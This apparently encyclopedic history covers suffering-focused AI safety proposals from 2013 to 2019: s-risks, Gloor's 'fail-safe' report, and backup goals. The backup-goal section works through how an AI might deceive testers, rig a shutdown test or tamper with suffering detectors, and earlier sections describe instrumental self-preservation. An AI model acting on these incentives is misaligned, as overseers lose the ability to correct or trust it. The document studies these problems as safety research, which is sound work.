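# Early suffering-focused proposals for fail-safe AI and worst-case AI safety, 2013 to 2019

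## Who proposed making AI failures less bad, and why

Suffering-focused AI safety is a small branch of the research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Most people who work on those risks try to keep powerful AI systems under human control. Between 2013 and 2019, a handful of writers at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) instead studied what people could do in advance to reduce suffering if that control fails. FRI was a very small organisation within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. It is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, in London.

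### An AI with the wrong goal

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers, or humanity at large, want. Writers on AI risk in the 2010s often pictured an advanced AI as an agent that maximizes a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. In the stock example, the number is a count of paperclips, so the AI ranks a galaxy full of paperclips above any world with fewer of them, whoever lives there. An uncontrolled AI is a powerful AI with goals its makers never intended to release into the world. Brian Tomasik, whose essays began this line of work, thought the paperclip picture "almost certainly too simplistic" because a real system might not be one unified agent with one clear goal, but used it in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) for lack of anything more realistic.

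Such a machine could take over the planet without being hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and computing power, and harder to reach once somebody has switched the agent off or rewritten its goal. Agents with very different final goals would therefore tend to share the same intermediate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* lists self-preservation and goal preservation among them, and Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, adds the colonisation of space, where most of the resources are.

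FRI's writers were mainly interested in what an AI would do after taking over. An AI that turns planets into paperclips would need robots, factories, and programs that do science and plan ahead. It might also simulate other minds, or the whole course of evolution, to learn something useful. If any of these helpers or simulated creatures can suffer, their suffering is instrumental, meaning a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since natural selection produced it in animals, so an AI might build it into its workers too. But Tomasik also noted that once the factories are running, most of the work could be fixed and mechanical, with few minds involved. Every estimate of how bad an uncontrolled AI would be depends on what it takes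 for a program to suffer, which nobody knows.

### Ranking disasters by suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term for moral views that give the prevention of suffering primary or particular importance. Most of these views leave room for other values. According to Knutsson and Vinding's *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (2024), they range from negative utilitarianism, the view that one should simply minimise suffering, to views that also include personal virtues, duties and rights. Knutsson and Vinding dispute the common suspicion that anyone who holds such a view must want the world to end. They argue that many of these views include rules against killing and destruction, and that believing nothing is positively good does not by itself determine what a person may do.

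An uncontrolled AI that kills every human could fill the galaxy with inert machinery or with a workforce of minds in constant distress. These outcomes are equally bad if only human survival matters. To people with suffering-focused views, the second is far worse, and it may be worth a great deal of effort to get the first instead. Human survival would not rule out such suffering, since surviving humans could run the same factories or simulations.

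The outcomes they most want to avoid are called suffering risks, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with so much severe suffering that it would far exceed all suffering on Earth so far.

### Tomasik's essays and the new institute

In July 2013 Tomasik started a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would study future suffering, according to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* on the wiki Timelines. In October Tomasik left a job at Microsoft to do research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page also gives July 2013 as the founding date and lists no expenses for that year, because volunteers did all the work. In 2014 the Foundational Research Institute spent 28,422 US dollars. It later became the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity active in the German-speaking countries.

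*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), the essay that set the institute's agenda, was written before the institute existed. Tomasik wrote the first version in December 2011 and made major additions up to October 2013. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than they prevent if they colonised space. They might seed other planets with wild animals, most of which die soon after birth. They might also run huge numbers of simulations of sentient creatures, or rely on "suffering subroutines", useful programs that happen to resemble the pain processes in brains. Each of these possibilities has a hopeful counterpart, such as missions to rescue suffering animals on other planets, but Tomasik judged the counterparts weaker. In the case of rescue missions, nobody has found any such animals, and environmentalists might object.

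The strongest reply Tomasik considered was that aliens would colonise the region if humans did not, and might be crueller. The calculation uses invented scores of −0.5 for human-led colonisation and −1 for alien colonisation. *Q* is the probability that something other than human compassion, such as an uncontrolled AI, steers the human wave, which then also scores −1. The expected score for colonising is −*Q* − 0.5(1 − *Q*), or −0.75 if *Q* is 0.5. The expected score for staying home is −*P*, where *P* is the probability that aliens come instead. With *Q* at 0.5, colonising is better only if *P* exceeds 0.75, and Tomasik found that much confidence about aliens hard to justify. Tomasik says that other values could reverse the result.

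Tomasik advised suffering reducers to let others pursue space colonisation in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than campaign against it. A campaign had a tiny chance of stopping colonisation, while a bargain had a fair chance of getting suffering reducers part of what they wanted. Tomasik also saw a 30% chance of being wrong about whether colonisation would increase or reduce suffering. This advice favoured measures that people with other values had no reason to oppose, and it shaped much of what FRI did afterwards.

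### Does AI safety work help or harm?

The bargain left open whether people who want to reduce suffering should support work on AI safety. The answer depends on whether uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering than AI under human control. If it would cause less, each success in AI safety makes things worse in their view. In a 2014 essay, Tomasik scored research on this question 10 out of 10 and work on AI control itself 4 out of 10. He set aside five to ten years for deciding whether human-controlled AI was desirable at all.

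To get started, Tomasik made up some numbers, in arbitrary units, with suffering negative.

| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Chance of enlarging the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
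| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild nature, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Undiscovered ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

The last line adds up the columns, which Tomasik did not do, and the totals come out slightly against human control. Elsewhere in the same essay, Tomasik writes that a first-guess calculation may favour human-inspired AI. Tomasik kept editing the page until January 2019, which may explain why the figures and the prose disagree. Either way, a gap of 18 between two columns of guesses is uninformative, and Tomasik warned of "huge error bars". Partial success at alignment complicated the comparison further, because an AI whose goals came close to human values and then slipped out of control might fill space with damaged versions of people, which a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to build. Better alignment could therefore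 raise the risk for a while before lowering it.

The same essay contains a way around the problem, which is to push for designs that would do less harm if they failed, even if failure stayed just as likely. If *p* is the probability that control fails, *F* the expected suffering if it does, and *C* the expected suffering if it does not, then total expected suffering is *pF* + (1 − *p*)*C*. Ordinary safety work lowers *p*, which helps only if *F* is larger than *C*, and Tomasik could not establish that it is. Lowering *F* helps whichever is larger, as long as it does not change *p* or *C*.

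Gloor argued for "fail-safe" measures in a June 2016 report, crediting Tomasik with its central idea. FRI had at first been "too focused" on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for suffering reducers, Gloor wrote, and that question might matter less than it had seemed. AI safety is a broad category, and some kinds of work within it may help a great deal even if others do harm. Nobody has to support or oppose all of it, and judging each kind of work separately allows progress that judging the whole category does not.

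Gloor suggested applying control research to whichever type of AI seemed most likely to reach superintelligence first. Part of Gloor's argument for this depended on uncontrolled AI being worse, on average, than controlled or nearly controlled AI. The same condition applies to any measure that changes how often failures happen, but not to measures that change only what a failure looks like. Tomasik worried that even these could be hard to achieve. To Tomasik, preventing an escaped AI from colonising space, for instance, looked about as hard as controlling the AI altogether.

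### The public case, 2016 and 2017

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (September 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor addressed people who cared about the long-term future but did not necessarily share FRI's ethics. They started from the term "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined to cover both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. This definition puts an empty universe and a miserable one in the same category. Althaus and Gloor wanted a separate category, s-risks, for astronomical suffering, which can occur even in a future that is very good overall. Their example is an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones.

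Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopia, many to a mixture of good and bad, and some to unprecedented suffering. The lottery's appeal depends on how much happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Althaus and Gloor suggested that people with suffering-focused values try to remove the worst tickets rather than buy more. They also thought this might be easier than achieving utopia, which requires a very specific outcome, whereas many different outcomes would avoid the worst suffering.

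Althaus and Gloor granted that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, perhaps a good deal more, but they rejected the ratio of a million to one that some effective altruists had given them in conversation. They mainly argued that many separate routes lead to astronomical suffering, and that several small probabilities can add up to a fairly large one. That is correct, but the same argument applies to unplanned happiness, as they conceded in a footnote. They answered that things people value occupy a smaller part of the space of possibilities than bad things do, and that giving even modest priority to suffering makes it outweigh the happiness. The second answer will persuade only readers who already give suffering that priority.

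The term "s-risk" reached a wider audience in June 2017, when Max Daniel of FRI gave a talk on it at an effective altruism conference in Boston. Later that year Kaj Sotala, a computer scientist who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a leading AI safety group, published the paper with Gloor in the journal *Informatica*. They argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could cause astronomical suffering through its workers and simulations, or through a flawed copy of human values. With the right goals and enough power to enforce them, it could also prevent suffering that would otherwise arise from ruthless competition or organised cruelty. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommended ordinary alignment research alongside safeguards aimed at s-risks in particular, a position more favourable to alignment research than Tomasik's calculations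 had suggested.

Sotala and Gloor spend much of the paper arguing that people need no special ethics to care about preventing vast suffering. They score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and non-existence as 0. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all of history, the total is negative, which is worse than extinction even for a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally. A smaller pocket of extreme suffering inside a happy civilisation need not be worse than extinction, but nearly everyone would still give something up to avoid it.

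Their claim that s-risks are comparable in probability to extinction is weaker. They support it with history, noting that better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible and industry made factory farming possible. They also acknowledge the counterargument that people are "not evil, just lazy", so cheap cultured meat could end factory farming, just as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. Sotala was more guarded in a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. He said that some at FRI thought extreme suffering might be even more likely than extinction, but that this view rested on many assumptions.

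### A new name, and the proposals in order

On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its staff found the old name "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), and they left "suffering" out of the new one because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity. The group had also moved to London and shifted its research towards conflict and cooperation between AI systems. It became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its *About us* page still lists reducing involuntary suffering as its primary ethical focus.

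The proposals, by date:

- 2014: Tomasik suggests AI designs that "fail safe", for example by minimising some quantity instead of maximising it.
- June 2016: Gloor's report gathers the fail-safe ideas and sorts them by the kind of failure they address.
- June 2016: backup goals, simpler and more cautious goals that take over if the main goal fails a test.
- June 2016: dummy goals, easily programmed test goals that would do little harm if an AI escaped with one.
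- 2017: Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI proposes keeping AI designs far from any that could produce fates worse than death.
- February 2018: Tobias Baumann publishes surrogate goals, otherwise meaningless goals that draw threats away from what an AI's owner values.
- 2018: Baumann sets out worst-case AI safety, a programme of technical work aimed at avoiding s-risks whether or not alignment succeeds.

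## The 2016 report that argued for "fail-safe" measures

In an eight-page report from June 2016 (FRI-16-1), Lukas Gloor classifies the terrible outcomes that advanced AI could bring, matches them to steps people might take in advance, and argues for a group of measures he calls "fail-safe". He describes the proposals as preliminary and leaves checking basic assumptions to later work.

Gloor defines "fail-safe" in a footnote on his first page. If control of the AI fails, a fail-safe measure at least makes the AI cause less suffering than it would have otherwise, though the failure may still kill everyone. This is much weaker than the engineering sense, in which a fail-safe machine goes into a harmless state when it breaks.

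In the acknowledgements, Gloor credits Tomasik with the central idea. Caspar Oesterheld and Max Daniel also contributed ideas and scenarios. Tomasik's 2014 essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk still hosts, covers the idea in only three sentences. Tomasik kept revising the page, so he may have added them after Gloor's report.

### Why steering away might be easier

Gloor starts with how much has to go right before AI produces a utopia, by which he means a flourishing future mostly free of suffering. He lists four conditions:

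1. The right group of people builds the AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead over its rivals to take control.
2. Those people know how to program good values into the AI, or how to make it learn them.
3. They have a satisfactory description of what those values are. They can write it out directly or use an extrapolation procedure, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.
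4. They get decision theory right (the rules by which an agent chooses an action, given its beliefs and goals) and protect the AI from many failures that are hard to foresee.

Gloor thought meeting all four conditions was the only safe way to reach utopia, though other ways might succeed by luck. He gave no probabilities. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be one in sixteen.

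People who mainly want to prevent suffering do not need to succeed at every step of that sequence. Some bad futures are much worse than others, so they can identify the worst ones and look for ways to avoid them. Gloor wrote that avoiding a subset of outcomes is easier than aiming for "one highly specific outcome", and in the report's abstract that it "might be much easier".

He also argued that other people were already trying for the best outcome, while hardly anyone was working to prevent the worst ones. He added that the measures were "positive or at worst 'unobjectionable'" to virtually all other value systems, so people who disagreed about ethics could support them together.

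### How an AI future could fill with suffering

Gloor divides bad outcomes by how far the makers of the first superintelligence got what they intended. In his Type I, "controlled AI gone bad", they got exactly what they intended, and their intentions were the problem. He gives four variants:

- Anthropocentrism: the AI gives no weight to the suffering of animals in its simulations, or of unfamiliar minds such as the programs that do its work.
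- Retributivism: the makers want to punish an outgroup, as religious fundamentalists might want to punish sinners.
- Lack of cooperation: the AI pursues something like the largest possible total of happiness and makes no concessions to people with other values.
- Libertarianism about computation: the makers give every living human a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some of the new owners enjoy hurting others.

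A happiness maximiser belongs among these even though it counts suffering as bad, because it would also count every delay as a loss. Sotala and Gloor illustrate this with Nick Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took the figure literally might send out colonising robots that suffer if designing painless ones took longer. Gloor guessed in a footnote that an AI that made concessions to suffering reducers might avoid most of this suffering while giving up no more than about 15% of the happiness it could have produced.

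Technical alignment does not protect against Type I. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a recent paper announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a closely related argument that aligning powerful AI with today's values could lock in today's moral mistakes.

Type II is the near miss, in which the makers knew the risks and tried to get things right but made a mistake. In the example Gloor calls "miserable creatures", the AI's goal includes a description of human-like beings and of conditions meant to be good for them. A programming error or loophole makes the conditions bad, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings. In his other example, the "black swan", the AI gives proper weight to sentient minds, but something more basic is wrong, such as its starting assumptions about what is probable, its picture of what exists, or its decision theory, and it acts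 in harmful ways that nobody could predict.

Type III is uncontrolled AI. Gloor thought its goals would rarely concern sentient beings unless designers had modelled the AI on the brain. That assumption looks weaker now that developers train leading systems on enormous amounts of human writing, most of it about people. Gloor expected the suffering to be a by-product, arising in three ways. The AI's worker programs might suffer. So might the creatures in its simulations of evolution, which it could run to learn, for example, how common aliens are and what they tend to value. The AI might also fight other expanding civilisations over resources, though they might compromise instead.

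Gloor does not discuss the physical limits on how many simulations an AI could run. Tomasik doubts that any computer smaller than a planet could simulate a planet's exact physical processes. If he is right, even an AI with billions of planets could run at most billions of exact copies, and it would have to simplify the simulations to run more. Simplifying may not remove the suffering, because a simplified simulation could still include detailed models of living things' cells, where minds would be.

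When Sotala and Gloor reused this material in 2017, they regrouped it by how the suffering comes about: suffering subroutines, "mind crime" (the mistreatment of minds inside simulations) and flawed versions of human values. They also added extortion, in which an AI creates suffering minds to pressure someone who cares about them. The 2016 grouping is more useful for planning because it shows when someone could intervene.

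### Matching measures to outcomes

| Class of measure | Main target | Examples | "Fail-safe"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influencing controlled AI | Controlled AI gone bad | Spread concern for animals and unfamiliar minds; fund the AI project with the best values | No |
| Targeted AI safety: differential progress | The worst near misses | Solve the problems behind the worst near misses first | Yes |
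| Targeted AI safety: where it is most needed | The worst uncontrolled AIs | Find control or shutdown methods for the kind of AI whose escape would be worst | Yes |
| Graceful fails | Near misses and uncontrolled AI | Backup goals; harmless test goals | Yes |

In a Type I outcome, the AI does what its makers want, so the only remedy is to change what they want. Spreading better values is therefore not a "fail-safe" measure, because control of the AI has not failed. Gloor noted that FRI and others in effective altruism had already thought a great deal about this class of outcomes.

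Targeted AI safety fits the report's footnote less well. A method for shutting down an especially dangerous kind of AI makes a failure less likely, but only graceful fails make a failure less harmful once it happens. Both count as fail-safe measures because they lower the average harm of the failures that still occur.

This helped with the question that had held FRI up, for a reason that simple arithmetic makes clear. Let *C* be the suffering expected if control succeeds, as before, and let each kind of failure *i* have probability *pᵢ* and cause suffering *Fᵢ*. Total expected suffering is the sum of the *pᵢFᵢ* plus *C* times the probability that control succeeds. Making failure *i* less likely by a small amount *d* lowers the total by *d*(*Fᵢ* − *C*). So targeted safety work reduces expected suffering if the failure it prevents is worse than success, even if the average failure is not.

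Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of futures end in a mild failure that causes 5 units of suffering, 10% end in a severe failure that causes 50, and 50% end in success, which causes 20. Expected suffering is then 17 units. General safety work that halves the probability of both kinds of failure raises it to 18.5, because it mostly replaces mild failures with successes, which cause more suffering. Halving the probability of only severe failures lowers it from 17 to 15.5. A graceful fail that leaves the probabilities unchanged but halves the suffering in severe failures lowers it to 14.5.

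To make near misses less likely, Gloor wanted researchers to compare ways of giving an AI its values by how bad the outcome would be if each failed at its weakest point. He left open whether a written-out goal would go wrong more often than an instruction to work out what people want, and whether corrigibility, meaning that the AI accepts correction and shutdown, would reduce astronomical suffering. Researchers would first settle the questions behind the worst outcomes, so that later progress in alignment would be unlikely to produce a near miss.

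For uncontrolled AI, Gloor compared "paradigms", his term for the basic architectures that might lead to superintelligence. One was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a reward signal. It looked promising in 2016 after DeepMind's successes. Such an agent might take over the world to secure its reward signal, and would then have plenty of resources left over for simulations and other side projects. Gloor thought work on interrupting these agents safely might therefore be especially valuable. Another paradigm was "ems", digital copies of human brains. If ems came first, later AIs would probably have brain-like designs and more human-like values, which would make near misses more likely.

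He warned that safety work must not speed up AI development, either in general or in the hard-to-control approaches it is meant to make safer. This seriously restricts his proposal, because making a dangerous architecture easier to control also makes it more attractive to build. The report gives no method for improving control without adding to that attraction.

The difficulty with graceful fails is getting people to use them. This is easiest in projects where the danger is a near miss, because the researchers already worry about safety and may welcome a backup goal that takes over if the main one fails. Researchers who take no precautions have little reason to listen. Gloor's best hope was to reach them early, while they still thought a sudden jump to superintelligence very unlikely, and to offer test goals that would do little harm if the jump happened anyway. Those goals would have to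 suit the researchers' ordinary work, since none of them would adopt the goals for safety's sake.

### Does a smaller target mean an easier task?

Gloor's inference compares a narrow target that people must hit with a set of outcomes that they need only avoid. Almost any future avoids the worst outcomes, so they are improbable, but people deciding what to work on need to know how much less probable they can make them. If the chance is 1% without any effort, whether a decade of research could lower it to 0.5% or would leave it unchanged depends on the mechanisms involved and can't be inferred from the size of the target.

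The number of possible futures of a given kind is also a poor guide to how likely that kind is, because developers do not pick futures at random. Most of them aim at something like human values, so near misses are more likely than their number alone would suggest.

Avoiding the worst outcomes also takes several successes at once. Gloor describes nine routes to vast suffering across his three types, and a measure against one may be useless against the others. For example, a backup goal would not restrain an AI's makers if they wanted to punish sinners. Althaus and Gloor argued three months later that many small risks add up to a fairly large one. If they are right, the total is also harder to reduce because it comes from many sources.

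Sotala and Gloor give a better argument in their 2017 paper. Human values are complicated, and an AI may need a very large number of details right to realise them. They write that it "seems much easier" to give an AI a goal that merely keeps it from creating a future with negative value. This argument is about how much people have to specify, and it can be checked against the four conditions.

Under the fail-safe approach, the first condition no longer requires the right group to win, but whichever group does win must have adopted the measure. The second hardly changes, because a modest goal is useless if nobody can install it. Gloor acknowledges that his approach still needs "enough controllability to predictably avoid outcomes with the most suffering". The third becomes much easier to meet, since people need only describe what to avoid, though they still need some account of which processes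 suffer if the goal mentions suffering. The fourth mostly stays, since a broken decision theory could spoil a cautious goal as well as an ambitious one.

The remaining claim is that if developers can install goals reliably, a modest goal is more likely to come out right than an ambitious one. This is a fair argument for backup goals in careful projects, but a much weaker one for Type III, where by definition the developers did not get the goals they intended.

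### How much do uncontrolled AIs differ?

Some of the measures also depend on uncontrolled AIs differing widely in how much suffering they cause, since otherwise there would be no point in influencing which kind escaped. Gloor says in the abstract that outcomes "might still differ enormously". His main argument is that an AI whose goal is easy to satisfy would have more resources to spare for simulations and other side projects. He weakens this argument in a footnote, saying that such an AI might also be easier to bargain with, and so might use its resources for other AIs in return for benefits.

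Tomasik's invented scores for a typical uncontrolled AI add up to −210, of which −100 is for the chance that it finds a way to enlarge the physical universe. He adds that an AI with a minimising goal, such as eliminating cancer, would aim to shrink the universe instead, and suggests replacing the −100 with perhaps +50, which brings the total to −60. The whole gap of 150 comes from a guess about changing the size of the universe, which may be physically impossible. Without that entry, both AIs score −110.

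Uncertainty about the harm is also different from variation between AIs. Nobody knows whether an AI's worker programs would suffer. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Tomasik quotes with some sympathy, suggests that an efficient superintelligence might do away with consciousness, since expert systems have little need for slow, deliberate attention. Most uncontrolled AIs would cause little suffering if she is right, but may cause a great deal if she is wrong. Because the answer would apply to nearly all of them, it gives no reason to prefer one uncontrolled AI to another. A fail-safe measure needs a difference between AIs that designers can control before the failure, and they have to know whether that difference would increase or reduce suffering.

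The measures rely on this variation to different degrees. Harmless test goals depend on it completely, and so does choosing which architecture to make safe based on how bad its escape would be. A backup goal needs only a smaller difference between the flawed main goal and the simple goal that replaces it. Work on the values of a controlled AI does not depend on the variation. Gloor's claim in his abstract about cases in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity therefore matters most for the measures he expected to be hardest to get adopted.

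### Neglect and agreement

People who work in the field say it is still neglected. *The case for suffering focused AI governance*, another recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that suffering has received comparatively little attention in AI governance. Its writers are advocates and their subject is policy, while Gloor's was mostly technical. Still, if few people took up his technical proposals either, the easy gains may still be available. Or people may have looked at the proposals and seen no way to start, and neglect is a good reason to work on a problem only when there is something useful to do.

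The claim of broad agreement is stronger, with one qualification. Sotala and Gloor point out that value systems disagree about measures that lower the risk of vast suffering but raise the risk of extinction. A classical utilitarian could even accept astronomical suffering if it came with still more happiness. Sotala and Gloor recommend measures that reduce one of the two risks without increasing the other, or that reduce both. A harmless test goal probably passes, because it has almost no downside. Switching to the approach with the mildest failures might not pass if that approach were also less likely to produce a good future. A safety net could also increase the number of failures if it made developers less cautious.

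### The change of title

The report exists in two versions. The original was titled *Suffering-focused AI safety: Why "fail-safe" measures might be our top intervention*. The copy on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website replaces everything after the colon with *In favor of "fail-safe" measures*. The only other differences are the institute's name, Gloor's affiliation and email address, and some links. The concluding section of the website copy still recommends the measures as an area "for FRI" to investigate. The Gloor page on the website gives July 2016 as the date of the last update, but the file must have been changed later because it uses the institute's name adopted in 2020. The title may have changed at any time between the original's publication and that later change.

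The new title suits the text better, because Gloor never ranks fail-safe measures against the other things FRI could have done, and his conclusion calls them only "a large and promising area". The change was not a retreat from the argument, since the abstract of both versions has the phrase "much easier" and Sotala and Gloor repeated the claim in 2017. The institute has since become more cautious. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that avoiding the worst cases "may be easier" than fully solving alignment. Overall, it says that reducing s-risks might be more solvable than other long-term priorities, "though this is unclear", partly because the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

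## Backup goals that take over when the main goal fails

Gloor described backup goals in a single paragraph in 2016. Designers would build an AI's goal in layers, with the goal they really want on top and a simpler, less ambitious one underneath. The lower goal would take over if the top layer did not meet certain safety criteria. Gloor left two difficulties unresolved. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the backup would have to take over in the right circumstances and no others.

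Caspar Oesterheld, who had contributed ideas to Gloor's report, wrote a 2016 paper on what he called backup utility functions. Tobias Baumann summarises it in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. The paper assumes that advanced AI will be a general agent with a utility function. If the primary function "fails", the agent falls back on a cautious secondary one that concentrates on preventing the worst outcomes. The secondary function is not meant to achieve what the primary one would have.

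### One goal with a condition in it

Suppose an AI has the goal *U*₁, and a separate mechanism replaces it with a backup goal, *U*₂, when something goes wrong. An AI that protects its goal then has a reason to disable the mechanism or hide whatever would trigger it. Baumann calls this incentive the crux for all safety constraints, since an AI might remove them by rewriting its own source code.

The proposed remedy is to write both goals, and the condition for switching, into one function:

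- *U* = *U*₁ if the AI passes test *T*
- *U* = *U*₂ if it does not

The AI now has a single goal, *U*, which never changes. If the AI fails the test, *U* itself requires it to pursue *U*₂, just as someone who plans to picnic if the day is dry and visit a museum if it rains is still following the plan at the museum. An AI that protects its goal from tampering would also protect the *U*₂ clause, because deleting the clause would change the goal. Baumann claims only that this design "might avoid" the incentive to resist.

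Combining the main and backup goals removes an AI's incentive to delete the backup, but the AI may still care a great deal about whether it passes the test.

### The same problem with a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already worked through a close relative of this design. Their agent has a normal utility function, which may be flawed, and a second function that rewards shutting down. Programmers hold a button. The obvious way to combine the two functions is to apply the normal one if nobody presses the button and the shutdown one if somebody does, which is Oesterheld's conditional with a button in place of *T*. They listed five requirements for a good combination. Translated to backup goals, they are:

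1. The AI pursues *U*₂ once it has failed the test.
2. It has no incentive to avoid failing.
3. It has no incentive to fail on purpose.
4. Any successors or subsystems it builds follow the same rule.
5. Otherwise it pursues *U*₁.

The simple conditional meets the first requirement but can easily violate the next two. Soares and colleagues proved this in a model where the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If an early action changes the chance of a press, the agent weighs what it loses by taking that action against what it gains by making the better branch more likely.

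Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI expects 100 points if it passes the test and 20 if it fails, and thinks it has a 40% chance of passing. Leaving the test alone is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 points. Deceiving the testers would lose it 10 points of *U*₁ if it passes but raise its chance of passing to 90%. That is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83 points, so it deceives them. If the designers instead make the *U*₂ branch worth 300 points, the AI wants to fail. Leaving the test alone is then worth 220 points, while cutting its chance of passing to 10%, with the same 10-point loss if it passes, is worth 279. Soares and colleagues thought this opposite error potentially very dangerous, because an agent that wants its button pressed but can't press it may do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

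With 100 points in each branch, the AI gains nothing from either trick. Designers can equalize the branches by adding the same constant to every *U*₂ score. This doesn't change how the AI behaves after the switch, because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. A backup goal can therefore have modest aims and still give a high score.

But this balance is hard to keep. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and starts to guard against shutdown because it now expects more from its normal goal. They examined utility indifference, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford philosopher and one of the paper's four authors. The technique adds a correction to the shutdown branch so that the two branches always have the same expected value. The agent then gains nothing by changing the odds of a press in the way described above.

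The agent will give up nothing to preserve the arrangement. If it writes software to run construction machinery, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. An AI with a backup goal balanced in this way could likewise build helpers that pursue its main goal, *U*₁, and have no backup.

The other fault is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It can therefore raise its own estimate of its prospects by arranging for the button to be pressed whenever things turn out badly. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the agent counts only outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, which leaves only heads. An AI with a backup goal might likewise take wild gambles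 and rig the test so that the backup goal takes over whenever a gamble fails. Soares and colleagues left the problem "wide-open" and suspected that no simple combination of two utility functions would solve it.

An AI with a backup goal has an incentive to interfere with the test that decides which goal it pursues only if its actions can change the result. Designers can remove this incentive, however much the AI values either outcome, by finishing the test before the AI can influence it and ensuring that nothing reopens the result. A button that stays live while the AI runs doesn't allow this. However, an early test catches only failures that appear early, so an AI whose flaw appears only once it has real power would already have passed.

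The conditional is also useless if nobody can install it, which restricts Oesterheld's design mostly to near misses.

### What the test could check

Most of the difficulty lies in defining failure. Anyone who could write a check for whether *U*₁ is what people want could have written a better *U*₁, so *T* has to detect signs of failure that are easier to describe than success.

Some of Baumann's other suggestions could provide the signal to switch to the backup goal. One is to train separate neural networks to detect actions that would lead to large amounts of suffering. Another is to watch for things that tend to accompany suffering, such as the creation of new sentient beings, and have the AI ask for human approval first. People could also give the signal themselves, as with a shutdown button. Baumann treats tripwires, traps that shut down an AI when it takes forbidden bait, as a separate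 measure and suggests comparing them with backup goals.

It also matters whether the condition refers to actual suffering or to a detector's report of it. If the goal is "pursue *U*₂ if the detector reports suffering", an AI that prefers *U*₁ can tamper with the detector. If the goal is "pursue *U*₂ if there is suffering", tampering doesn't help the AI, but somebody must define suffering precisely enough for a machine, which Baumann lists as a separate unsolved problem. In both cases, the AI may still have reason to change the facts, which is fine if it does so by preventing suffering.

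Designers would also struggle to tell how good their test was. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that a practical set of evaluations is rarely large enough to contain the failures that matter. For example, a failure that occurs once in a million interactions has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials. The method they study extrapolates from the worst cases seen in testing. It usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error, but that bias is offset when a rare and serious kind of failure never appears in testing.

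### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an AI's main goal fails with probability 0.3. The designers value success at 50, failure at −100, and a world run by the backup goal at −5. Without a backup, the expected value is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5.

Add a test that catches 60% of failures and wrongly switches 5% of successes to the backup:

- Successes left alone: 0.7 × 0.95 × 50 = 33.25
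- Successes switched by mistake: 0.7 × 0.05 × (−5) = −0.175
- Failures caught: 0.3 × 0.6 × (−5) = −0.9
- Failures missed: 0.3 × 0.4 × (−100) = −12

The total is about 20.2, four times the original value, even though the test misses two failures in five. If *h* is the share of failures caught and *m* the share of successes switched by mistake, the gain is 28.5*h* − 38.5*m*.

| Failures caught | Successes switched by mistake | Expected value |
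| --- | --- | --- |
| No backup | – | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 33.5 |
| 90% | 5% | 28.7 |
| 60% | 5% | 20.2 |
| 60% | 20% | 14.4 |
| 30% | 5% | 11.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 100% | 100% (always use the backup) | −5.0 |

A test that does no better than chance makes things slightly worse, because it rejects successes at the same rate as it catches failures. With these values, the test is worth having only if it flags failures at least 1.35 times as often as successes, which is a modest requirement.

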